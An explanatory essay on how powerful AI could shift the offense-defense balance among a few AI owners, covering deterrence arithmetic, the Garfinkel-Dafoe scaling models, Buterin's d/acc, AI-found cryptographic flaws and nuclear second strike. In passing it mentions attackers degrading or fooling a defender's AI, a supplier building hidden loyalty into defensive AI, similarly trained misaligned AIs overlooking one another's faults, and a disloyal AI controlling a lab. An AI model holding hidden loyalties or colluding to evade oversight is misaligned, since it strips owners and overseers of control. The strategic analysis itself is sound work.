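People also use "offense-defense balance" to mean how much damage an attack does, or how easily one state can coerce another. After reviewing these meanings, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that it is more useful to ask which way AI shifts the balance than which side the balance favors now.

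### Two rivals, two balances

Suppose A must spend $3 to overcome each $1 of B's defenses, while B needs only $1 to overcome each $6 of A's, perhaps because A still runs old software.

| | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B | 3 | 1 |
| B attacks A | 1 | 6 |

The ratio of attack spending to the defense spending it can overcome is 3:1 when A attacks B and 1:6 when B attacks A. A must therefore spend $3 to overcome a dollar of B's defenses and $6 to stop a dollar of B's attack, so attacking costs A half as much as defending. B must spend about 17 cents to overcome a dollar of A's defenses and about 33 cents to stop a dollar of A's attack, so attacking is half the price for B too.

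The price of attack relative to defense is always the same for both sides, because for each it is the product of the two balances. Here that product, called the compound offense-defense balance, is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2. When it is below 1, both rivals get more from money spent on offense than on defense, even A, whose attacks are expensive.

This doesn't mean either of them will attack. The compound balance leaves out what each could gain or lose in a war, and A would be attacking a rival that outmatches it in both directions. But a government that only wants to survive may still notice that disabling B's weapons takes fewer resources than stopping them once they are used.

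Now suppose A cuts its computers off from every outside network. B's attack becomes much more expensive, and the balance when B attacks moves from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance rises from 1:2 to 3:1, so both rivals now do better by spending on defense. But a third owner, C, has a self-spreading program that could wreck A's machines. C has never used it because it would have spread through the shared networks and wrecked C's machines too. Now that A is disconnected, C could bribe an employee to carry in a copy, and the program would not spread back out, so C no longer has that reason to hold back.

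Whether A's wall made the world safer depends on how one combines the balances between pairs. If the compound balance between A and C is now 1:50, its geometric mean with the 3:1 balance between A and B is about 1:4, which favors offense. But nobody has shown that averaging is the right method, and one very dangerous pair could start a war that draws in everyone else. Five owners make ten pairs, with twenty balances among them.

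A shift toward defense is also not always an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states choosing how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterring attacks takes heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and cheap. This last result is hard to apply to weapons that could kill a large part of the world's population within hours.

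### When waiting to defend is too late

An owner that fears a reckless rival can build defenses or carry out a pivotal act before the rival has a dangerous system. The pivotal act is necessary only if two things are true of some weapon that powerful AI makes possible.

First, fighting with the weapon favors either offense or intelligence. It favors intelligence if a smarter AI can beat a much larger force. Suppose two AIs command fleets of drones, and one is somewhat smarter. If the other can compensate with 10 percent more drones, a richer rival with the weaker AI has little to worry about. If it needs a hundred times as many, even a slight lead in AI is overwhelming.

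Second, the weapon is cheap to build or easy to build in secret. Nuclear weapons strongly favor offense, but they require scarce uranium and large facilities that are hard to hide, so other states can usually detect a new program early and put pressure on it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon in a garage, no treaty would hold, and the only protection left might be stopping people before they started.

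A pivotal act is unnecessary if conflict favors defense and material resources, or if every weapon that breaks this rule is expensive and visible enough to ban. People who accept what might be called the adverse-selection argument think neither condition is likely to hold, because an attacker can choose the kind of conflict while a defender has to be ready for every kind. If defense has the advantage in nineteen kinds of conflict out of twenty, the attacker will choose the twentieth. Similarly, an owner with the smartest AI but few factories can compete where intelligence matters most, such as in trading or product design, and use the profits to buy factories. Each new generation of AI may also create more kinds of conflict to choose from, so a balance that favors defense may last only months.

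This argument seems to predict far too many easy victories. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine in 2022 but failed to conquer it. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, a large advantage in one theater, but Germany lost the war. Weapons that give the attacker a decisive advantage have been rare, with nuclear weapons the main exception, and the side that wins in one theater often loses elsewhere.

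One reply is that most aggressors want to take what their victims have rather than destroy it. Russia, for example, could have annihilated Ukraine with its nuclear arsenal but did not. Another is that hopelessly one-sided wars tend not to happen because the weaker side gives in, so historians mostly study closer contests.

The first reply is weaker in a world of obedient AIs. An AI with no use for people might be content with a ruined planet, but an owner who wants to rule usually wants something left to rule, and so would avoid some of the cheapest and most destructive methods of attack. An owner who would accept the ruin could still use them.

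History also gives some reason to doubt that new technology will upset the balance. Per-capita deaths in war show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though weapons changed from swords to airstrikes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the death rate may depend mostly on how many losses a society will bear before it gives up. The First World War killed an enormous number of people even though trenches and machine guns favored the defender. The yearly rate has also varied between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people, and a hundredfold rise from a higher starting point could kill everyone in the world.

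### One breach may be enough

A common model of defense is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an attack succeeds only if it passes through a hole in every slice. If four independent layers each stop 80 percent of attacks, about 0.16 percent (0.2 to the fourth power) get through.

The layers help only against attacks that have to pass through them. Suppose an attacker can choose among six domains, such as computer networks and biology, and winning any one of them is enough to take over. Even if the defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each domain, and the outcomes are independent, their chance of holding all six is only about 74 percent. In the extreme case, the defenders cannot hold one of the domains at all, and defending the other five cannot prevent a takeover. The single-domain rule is that offense beats the defense as a whole if it beats defense in even one domain that is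 sufficient for a takeover.

Researchers who have rated the domains one by one, and who call their ratings speculative, estimate the current position roughly as follows:

| Domain | Estimated balance now | How defensive AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Faster detection and countermeasures |
| Computer networks | Moderately favors offense | Mathematically checked code, automatic repairs |
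| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps offense | Automatic checking of claims |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Advisers that recognize manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better surveillance, hardened infrastructure |
| Control of key economic niches | Uncertain | Occupying the niches first |

The rule is true by definition, so its importance depends on which domains are sufficient by themselves. Some probably are not. An owner that persuaded a rival's voters of something false would still face the rival's army. An owner that broke into its rivals' networks might gain a great deal or very little, depending on whether the rivals' weapons could work offline. Biology is the most worrying domain because a pathogen might kill enough people to end organized resistance, although it would also endanger an owner with human allies and heirs.

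### Whether good AIs can hold off bad ones

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that well-behaved AGIs could protect everyone from a dangerous one. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs with the power they would need, and the defenders may lack resources. They may also have to prevent some dangerous AGIs from being built in the first place. Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

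He sees three ways out, all of them extreme. Someone could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI. People could hand defense over to a friendly AGI that they cannot correct or switch off. Or a catastrophe could shock the survivors into building a massive defense against all AGIs. None of these would preserve a world of five owners with obedient AIs. The first needs somebody powerful enough to enforce the ban, the second takes control of defense away from the owners, and the third depends on a catastrophe that leaves enough people alive to build the defense.

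Vitalik Buterin is much more hopeful. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" and an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argues for speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack, instead of speeding up all technology or trying to stop it. He calls this position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) estimates how far defenses could slow the spread of a biological attack. Better indoor air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, and Buterin puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He thinks this would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. In a population without immunity, each person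 with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others. A factor of 18 would therefore be just about enough, but with a factor of 10 each patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, so the outbreak would continue. A disease designed to spread could be more contagious than measles.

Buterin accepts that a biological war between AIs would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did, but he does not require defenses to give full protection. An AI or owner that already has a good position in the world may decide not to attack if the attack would probably at least partly fail.

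For this to work, he writes, three conditions must hold. Local authorities must run physical security, with no single power controlling all of them. The attacker must be unable to hack every defense at once. And the attacker must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He regards the first as a political choice that people could get right or wrong. On the second, he expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to strongly favor defense, because developers with highly capable AI can find the flaws in their software before they release it. On the third, he wants people to have loyal AI on their own devices to warn them about manipulation. This AI could be slightly less capable than the manipulator, because it would be working with the person being targeted.

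These arguments lead Buterin to favor spreading AI widely. He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he sees more danger than many safety researchers do in American labs racing to beat China and in hostility to open-weight models. He wants more effort to go into protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less into hunting down attackers. He still wants to slow down superintelligence to give defenders more time.

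Kokotajlo agreed about open models and about the danger of building up a single AI hegemon, but thought that armor sometimes isn't available. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't feasibly give everyone enough body armor to make murder impossible. He also distinguished between surviving an attack and winning a war. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to a robot army from the world's largest economies. And he asked who would supply the loyal advisers if the only company with good enough AI was the one they were meant to guard against.

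That last objection fits *AI 2027*, where a disloyal AI controls the leading company, better than a world with five owners. A European government that distrusted one American lab could buy its AI adviser from another. The point about France applies equally to both scenarios, whoever commands the robots.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligence, made a different complaint in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, though he said he had not yet read Buterin's essay. If defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in preventing the next pandemic.

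Yudkowsky questions whether people will pay for the defenses Buterin proposes. An owner has a strong reason to protect its own data centers and leaders, but less reason to put air filters in a stranger's school. Some of these defenses could therefore be missing even though they are cheap and effective. This would likely leave the public unprotected against powerful owners who are safe from one another.

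### What happens as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defense often changes when both sides double their spending. A fixed ratio such as 3:1 assumes that it stays the same, so if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million of defenses, then $6 million should just overcome $2 million.

They start with software. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws that an attacker could use. The attacker finds some of them and the defender finds and repairs others, each searching at random and each finding one flaw per unit of effort. What the attacker wants is a zero-day, a flaw that it knows about and the defender does not. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, the expected number of zero-days is:

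min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. When both sides make the same small effort, they mostly find different flaws, so more effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. When both make the same large effort, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to use.

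Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a ground invasion. In their main example, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front and needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the blow will fall, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as many as will fit into a few points. Their formulas give these results when the two sides invest equally:

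| Investment by each side | Zero-days, if there are 10 flaws | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, at most 1 unit of force can usefully fight at any one point. With 3 units on each side, the defender has 0.3 at every point. The attacker sends 1 unit to each of three points, loses 0.6 at each, and gets 1.2 through in total. With 5 units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is exactly enough to stop 1 attacking unit.

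Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first by exploiting gaps, and the defender benefits later by closing them. In one of their examples, France's fortified Maginot Line before the Second World War did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defense might have done much better. AI could have a similar effect by making gaps so much easier to find that it is as if everyone had invested more. The model then predicts a dangerous period followed by a safer one.

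The safer period may begin later than the table suggests, because the table counts flaws and, by the single-domain rule, one flaw may be enough. If one flaw would open a system, its defender has to find practically all of them. When each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the attacker has only 0.9 zero-days on average, but that means a 90 percent chance of having found the one flaw the defender missed. When each side finds eight, the attacker has a 98 percent chance of having at least one zero-day. In a system with 1,000 flaws, of which each side finds 990, the attacker can expect to have about ten.

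However, the model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender, who can fix what the attacker would have found. So rivals may be safest if they run different software but use similar AI to search it for flaws.

Some kinds of conflict have no safer period. In missile defense, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in the number of missiles and interceptors to keep favoring offense. If each incoming missile meets two interceptors, and each interceptor succeeds half the time, a quarter of the missiles survive, so two get through out of eight, and twenty out of eighty. The defender cannot keep adding interceptors without limit, because they would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones can coordinate and hover, so they might eventually be able to close the gaps, but Garfinkel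 and Dafoe are far from certain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that where AI approaches the limit of what any system could do, having the better model may no longer help defenders much, and the outcome then depends on the underlying balance between attack and defense.

Two later works qualify the result for cybersecurity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions whether ordinary companies will invest in defense. A company that doesn't invest never reaches the safer period, because in the model above, every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day if only the attacker invests. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds that attackers can target the defender's AI. In its model, the attacker gains both from stronger attacks and from degrading the AI that the defender has deployed. The second gain starts at zero and grows as the defender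 deploys more AI, so an early defensive advantage can erode as the defender invests. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily an attacker can fool or disable the AI guarding a network.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the only domain where people can already observe capable AI in both attack and defense. Two results from the second half of 2026 are relevant to the theory.

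The first concerns HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

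Defenders gained from this because Anthropic disclosed the flaw before anyone was using HAWK. It told HAWK's designers in June and published in late July, and the designers withdrew HAWK. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), published by the security company Entrust, calls the episode encouraging because the evaluation process worked. But if the world had adopted HAWK, and a government had discovered the same attack ten years later and kept it secret, that government could have forged its rivals' signatures.

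More than one system has this ability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. If several owners have AI this capable, the others will probably soon discover any flaw that one of them finds. Owners then have less reason to keep flaws secret and more reason to fix them quickly.

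The second result helped attackers. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a number with 260 digits (862 bits), on September 3, 2026. The previous record had stood since February 2020. Scientific American traces the public challenge numbers used to test RSA to a list that the company RSA Security published in 1991. It also reported that Lu gave very few details of his method, so it is unclear from the announcement how much AI had helped.

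Anyone still relying on short RSA keys lost some security, and so did anyone whose old messages an enemy has recorded. For everyone else the defense is easy. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking an 862-bit key takes about as much work as trying 2^74 possibilities. The standard estimate for a 2048-bit key, which most websites already use or exceed, is 2^112, or about 275 billion times as much. Using the longer key takes a fraction of a second of computing. Few balances favor defense so heavily, although someone has to replace the old keys, and some of them are in machines that nobody has updated for years.

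Buterin's endgame also involves AI that can formally verify code, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof that a program has no flaws of a certain type brings the attacker's expected number of zero-days of that type to zero, without the defender having to find the flaws one at a time.

Such a proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error when its input is below a set size does not stop an attacker from using another type of error, a larger input, or any of the many programs that nobody has proved anything about. A proof also cannot show that people chose the right property to prove. Buterin himself expects such flaws to survive, because human intentions are so hard to write down.

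Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts a dangerous period between today's software and fully verified software. Anthropic says AI models already find so many flaws that people struggle to check and repair them all. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and can test it by trying it. The defender has to confirm each report, write a repair, make sure the repair breaks nothing else, and install it on every machine. AI can speed up all of these steps, but an owner that lets its AI change the software in its power stations without human review is taking a different risk.

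The five owners could probably get through this period, since they would have the best AI and strong reasons to use it on their own systems. An ambitious owner would then have to look for another weak point, which could be biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Buterin's filters, lamps and sensors would have to be installed one building at a time, which is much slower than sending a software repair to a billion machines overnight.

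## Deterring a single reckless actor

An imperfect defense can still prevent an attack if the attacker expects to lose more by trying than by holding back. Deterrence by denial means making an attack likely to fail, perhaps by repairing software or installing air filters. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a harmful response, such as a counterattack or a trade embargo. Suppose four of five owners want peace and the fifth is willing to gamble with catastrophe. The four can rely on denial only if they protect everything the fifth might attack, and on punishment only if the fifth fears them.

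### What a threat of punishment needs

A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if somebody notices the attack and traces it, somebody can still respond, and the attacker believes they will and has something to lose.

How easily an attack can be traced depends on the kind of attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because US sensors would detect the raid and very few states could carry it out. Hacking, sabotage and assassination are easier to deny. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, but a pathogen could be both deadly and hard to trace.

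An attacker who strikes first tries to destroy the target's ability to respond. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a successful attack permanently disables its target, so any punishment would have to come from allies or from forces the attacker missed.

Threats of punishment can be hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the punisher too. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out threats over the past decade. In June 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers, although Moscow had long insisted that even a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the raid as part of a wider failure of nuclear threats. That conclusion may be too broad, since Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and the raid did not threaten Russia's.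 But the raid does show that an attacker may ignore even a threat of terrible retaliation if it thinks its attack is too small to trigger it.

### When an attack pays

These conditions fit into the earlier test of whether an attack is worth its risks. As before, *p* is the chance of success and V the value of victory. Let *q* be the chance that somebody punishes a failed attack, and C the size of the penalty. If staying at peace counts as zero, attacking pays when

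*p* × V > (1 − *p*) × *q* × C

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the penalty is 50, and punishment is 90 percent likely after a failure.

| Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 42.75 | No |
| 40% | 40 | 27 | Yes |

The threat deters the owner with a 5 percent chance but not the one with a 40 percent chance, because the break-even point is about 31 percent. Both owners face the same threat, so the difference comes from how well their targets can defend themselves.

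The chance of punishment depends on several steps. Suppose the others have a 90 percent chance of noticing the attack, a 70 percent chance of tracing it, a 90 percent chance of still being able to respond, and a 50 percent chance of being willing to. Each step is at least as likely as not, but multiplied together they give only a 28 percent chance of punishment. The break-even chance of success then falls from 31 percent to about 12, so an attack with a 15 percent chance of success becomes worthwhile for the attacker.

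The inequality also assumes that peace is worth zero to the attacker. An owner that fears a later attack will accept worse odds, as the cautious owner in the earlier example did. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation. He therefore treats reassurance and threats as parts of the same problem. A promise that nobody will attack can deter an anxious owner as much as doubling the penalty, if the owner believes it.

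### When the penalty means nothing

If the attacker does not care about the penalty, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes zero, and any chance of success is enough reason to attack. A dying dictator might not care what happens to his country, and a sect that wants to end the world might welcome retaliation.

Denial can still work, but only if an attack uses up something the attacker values. If an attempt uses up resources worth 10 to the attacker, a prize of 100 justifies it only when the chance of success is above 10 percent. Mueller notes in a footnote that if an attack takes few resources, there is little reason not to try, however small the chance of success. Some ways of attacking AI systems take few resources, unlike most conventional warfare.

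An attacker can also repeat attacks that take few resources. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, twenty attempts have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So the others need to stop this attacker after its first failure, by seizing its computers or arresting its leaders. The threat of prison may deter a burglar, and being in prison keeps him from burgling. Only the second effect works against an owner that fears nothing, and the others must be able to survive the first attempt.

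### Many owners, many years

Suppose each owner independently has a 1 percent chance of being undeterrable, meaning that no threat of punishment would stop it from attacking. The chance that at least one of *n* owners is undeterrable is then 1 − 0.99^*n*. An undeterrable owner's attack may fail, so the table also gives the chance of at least one successful attack if each such owner attacks once.

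| Number of owners | At least one is undeterrable | At least one succeeds, if attempts work 5% of the time | At least one succeeds, if attempts work 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% | 33% |

If there were only nine owners, threats of retaliation could probably deter all of them. Among a hundred owners, there would probably be at least one whom threats could not deter, so the world's safety would depend on denial, which means preventing an attack from succeeding.

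Time adds to the risk in a similar way, because leaders change and each year brings new chances for an attack. Whether the world can expect to survive depends on how the yearly risk changes. The next table compares three cases in which the risk of a catastrophic attack starts at 2 percent a year. In the first, it stays there. In the second, it shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year. In the third, it shrinks more slowly, from 1/50 in the first year to 1/51 in the second, 1/52 in the third, and so on.

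| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 36% | 13% | 0.004% |
| Falling by 5% a year | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Falling slowly | 49% | 33% | 9% |

When the risk falls by 5 percent a year, all future yearly risks add up to only 40 percentage points, and the world has about a two-in-three chance of never suffering a catastrophe. In the slow case the risk also falls forever, but the total has no limit, so a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. Herd's prediction that a takeover will happen sooner or later therefore requires that the risk never reach zero and not shrink too quickly. Better defenses could reduce the risk, while a growing number of owners would raise it.

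The assumption that owners are independent is doubtful, because the same economic crisis or the same bad advice from one AI model could make many of them reckless together. In the extreme case, where either all hundred owners are undeterrable or none is, the chance of facing at least one is still 1 percent, but if they all are, nobody is left to resist. The 1 percent figure is also invented, and the people who end up owning powerful AI are not a random sample. Ruthlessness may help someone win control of a company or a country. But a government or a large company has ministers, directors and engineers who can refuse to take part, although obedient AI could replace some of them.

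The risks in different years are not independent either. Suppose an undeterrable owner has a 20 percent chance of attacking each year, and ten years pass without an attack. An undeterrable owner would probably have attacked by then, so by Bayes' rule, the chance that at least one of the hundred owners is undeterrable falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. A peaceful decade is therefore evidence that the present owners can be deterred, but only weak evidence about their successors.

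### The few who would destroy anyway

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), applies this reasoning to whole populations. He imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but among billions, some would want to, out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". If only one person in a million belonged to it, it would include about 8,000 people worldwide.

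Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no body can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

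An attack that does more harm can endanger the world even if it is harder to carry out. If five people with some skill could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

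Bostrom describes a separate danger that needs only a few powerful actors, which he calls a safe first strike. The actors have ordinary motives, but only the one who attacks first survives. A handful of owners would be little worry if only one in a million possible owners would start a nuclear war, but they become dangerous when fear or profit gives almost any owner a reason to attack. Threats of punishment can help with this danger because they give people with ordinary motives a reason not to attack. They are nearly useless against what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves. To stop those people, he considers preventive policing, which might require constant surveillance of everyone.

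There are only five owners, so their situation is closer to the first-strike case. The hypothesis becomes more relevant if equally strong AI spreads to thousands of people, or if the five sell access to theirs and someone gets around the safeguards.

### A network of enforcers

Having more owners also means having more potential enforcers. If a hundred owners have similar resources and one of them attacks, the other 99 together have about 99 times as much as the attacker. They can use their AIs to watch it, cut off its chips and electricity, and disarm it by force. To join in, each owner only has to conclude that the attacker will lose and that it is better to be on the winning side, even if the owners are not good people and share no values.

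This example shows how such a network could sustain itself. One of the five owners attacks, and each of the other four decides whether to help stop it. If at least three help, enforcement succeeds and each of the four gets a payoff of 10, but the enforcers cut off trade with any owner who stood aside, which lowers that owner's payoff by 5. If fewer than three help, the attack ruins all four, and each gets 0. In either case, helping lowers an owner's payoff by 2.

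| What one owner does | If the other three help | If none of the others helps |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 8 | −2 |
| Stands aside | 5 | 0 |

An owner that expects the others to help against an aggressor should help too. This requires no world government, and it gives a would-be aggressor good reason to stay peaceful, since it would face all four other owners. A major strength of the idea is that enforcement can also stop an attack from succeeding, even if the aggressor doesn't care about punishment, because the others outnumber it.

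But if an owner expects the others to do nothing, it should do nothing as well, as in the stag hunt. Enforcement also works only if no owner is far enough ahead to beat all the others combined and the enforcers can act before the damage is done. Earlier sections questioned both conditions. If a single attack that takes few resources is enough to win, a reckless owner can succeed even when outnumbered 99 to 1.

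Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped invent modern neural networks, has a similar view. He compares defensive AI to the police rather than the army, with authority over AI systems and not over people. Ordinary policing works fairly well even though some criminals escape, because criminals rarely gain enough from crime to take over a country. The comparison is weaker when a single crime could kill millions, because a city could not tolerate a police force that stopped only half of attempted plagues, even though it can tolerate one that solves half its murders.

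### Who pays, who may act, and who watches the police

Enforcement benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. Suppose stopping an aggressor would cost 30 and would be worth 20 to each of four owners. The total benefit of 80 is well above the cost, but no owner would pay for it alone. In the network above, the penalty for standing aside solves this problem, but whoever imposes the penalty also loses trade. Very large owners make enforcement easier. If one of the four valued the result at 40, it would pay the full cost itself, as great powers sometimes do, but it would then also decide which aggressors to stop.

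The law also makes defense harder. Courts can punish the owners of an obedient AI, so those owners will usually want it to stay within the law, while an aggressor's AI can steal money, break into servers and blackmail officials. Defenders do have some advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money and help from the authorities, but they may have no right to act before the aggressor commits a crime. A company that suspects a competitor of designing a weapon can call the police, but they need evidence, and the company cannot legally break into the competitor's data center to look for it.

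Legislators could make it a crime to run an unregistered cluster of AI chips above a certain size, which would let the police act before anyone is hurt. Laws against conspiracy and the possession of explosives already allow this in many countries. A chip registration law would help only where a government can enforce it, and it would need to cover owners who can move their computers abroad.

The rules between states are looser but no more helpful. Mueller notes that attacking just before an enemy does may be legal, but attacking now because a later fight would be harder usually is not. Waiting for proof of an imminent attack lengthens the time a government takes to defend itself. If an enemy can strike within hours of ordering an attack, a government that follows this rule may learn of the danger too late.

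Collusion could also undermine the police. The five AIs are assumed not to conspire against their owners, but the owners might conspire with one another and turn the network into a cartel that treats every newcomer as an aggressor. Enforcers might also buy their defensive AI from the same supplier, which could build in a hidden loyalty to itself. If the systems turned out to be slightly misaligned, those trained in the same way might have the same fault and overlook it in one another. Using AI from different developers reduces the last two risks but makes coordination somewhat harder.

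### What the nuclear record suggests

The nearest historical argument is about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that it does, if the weapons spread slowly. A state with even a few bombs that could survive an attack can threaten to destroy some of its enemy's cities, and no gain from war is worth that loss. Waltz thought this would deter even reckless rulers, because the danger is obvious and they want a country left to rule.

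Scott Sagan, who published a book-length debate with Waltz in 1995, answered that the organizations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes. Military officers may favor attacking a rival before it grows stronger. They may also fail to hide their own weapons well enough to survive a first strike. Accidents happen even when leaders are careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace while both countries were on alert.

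Events have not settled the argument. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits Waltz's view. But only nine states have them, so the record can't show what would happen if fifty did. The limited war that India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, fits Sagan's view, as do the many near misses of the Cold War.

Much of Waltz's argument would apply to a few governments with powerful AI, because they have cities to lose and can be located. It applies poorly to private owners. A company has no population to threaten, and its founder may be able to leave the country. Waltz also preferred that nuclear weapons spread slowly rather than rapidly, but AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied in an afternoon. Sagan's argument applies better. An obedient AI would remove some human errors, but it would also carry out a hasty order faster and without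 the reluctance that has sometimes led officers to wait for confirmation.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would still work

Governments that already have nuclear weapons might fall back on them if an AI-armed rival attacked. The important capability is a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It changes the inequality because the attacker faces the penalty even if its attack succeeds. With the earlier numbers, attacking is worthwhile only if *p* × 100 is more than 0.9 × 50, or 45. The owner with a 40 percent chance of success, whom the ordinary threat failed to deter, now holds back. If the expected penalty is greater than the prize, attacking isn't worthwhile at any chance of success.

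*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that artificial superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage only by undermining its rivals' ability to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this might attack the data centers before the project was finished. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give such an advantage, to show that a race for it would be dangerous by the racers' own assumptions. The paper is therefore not evidence that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence.

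Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, to escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. They think all of these would be very hard, even with advanced AI.

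AI could help locate submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired general Shanahan warns that doing this reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. But seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and the defender can use decoys. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 98 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have only an 82 percent chance of sinking them all, if the outcomes were independent. A breakthrough in detection might expose all ten together, raising that chance toward 98 percent. The attacker would still have to find every truck-mounted missile at the same time, and it could never rehearse the attack.

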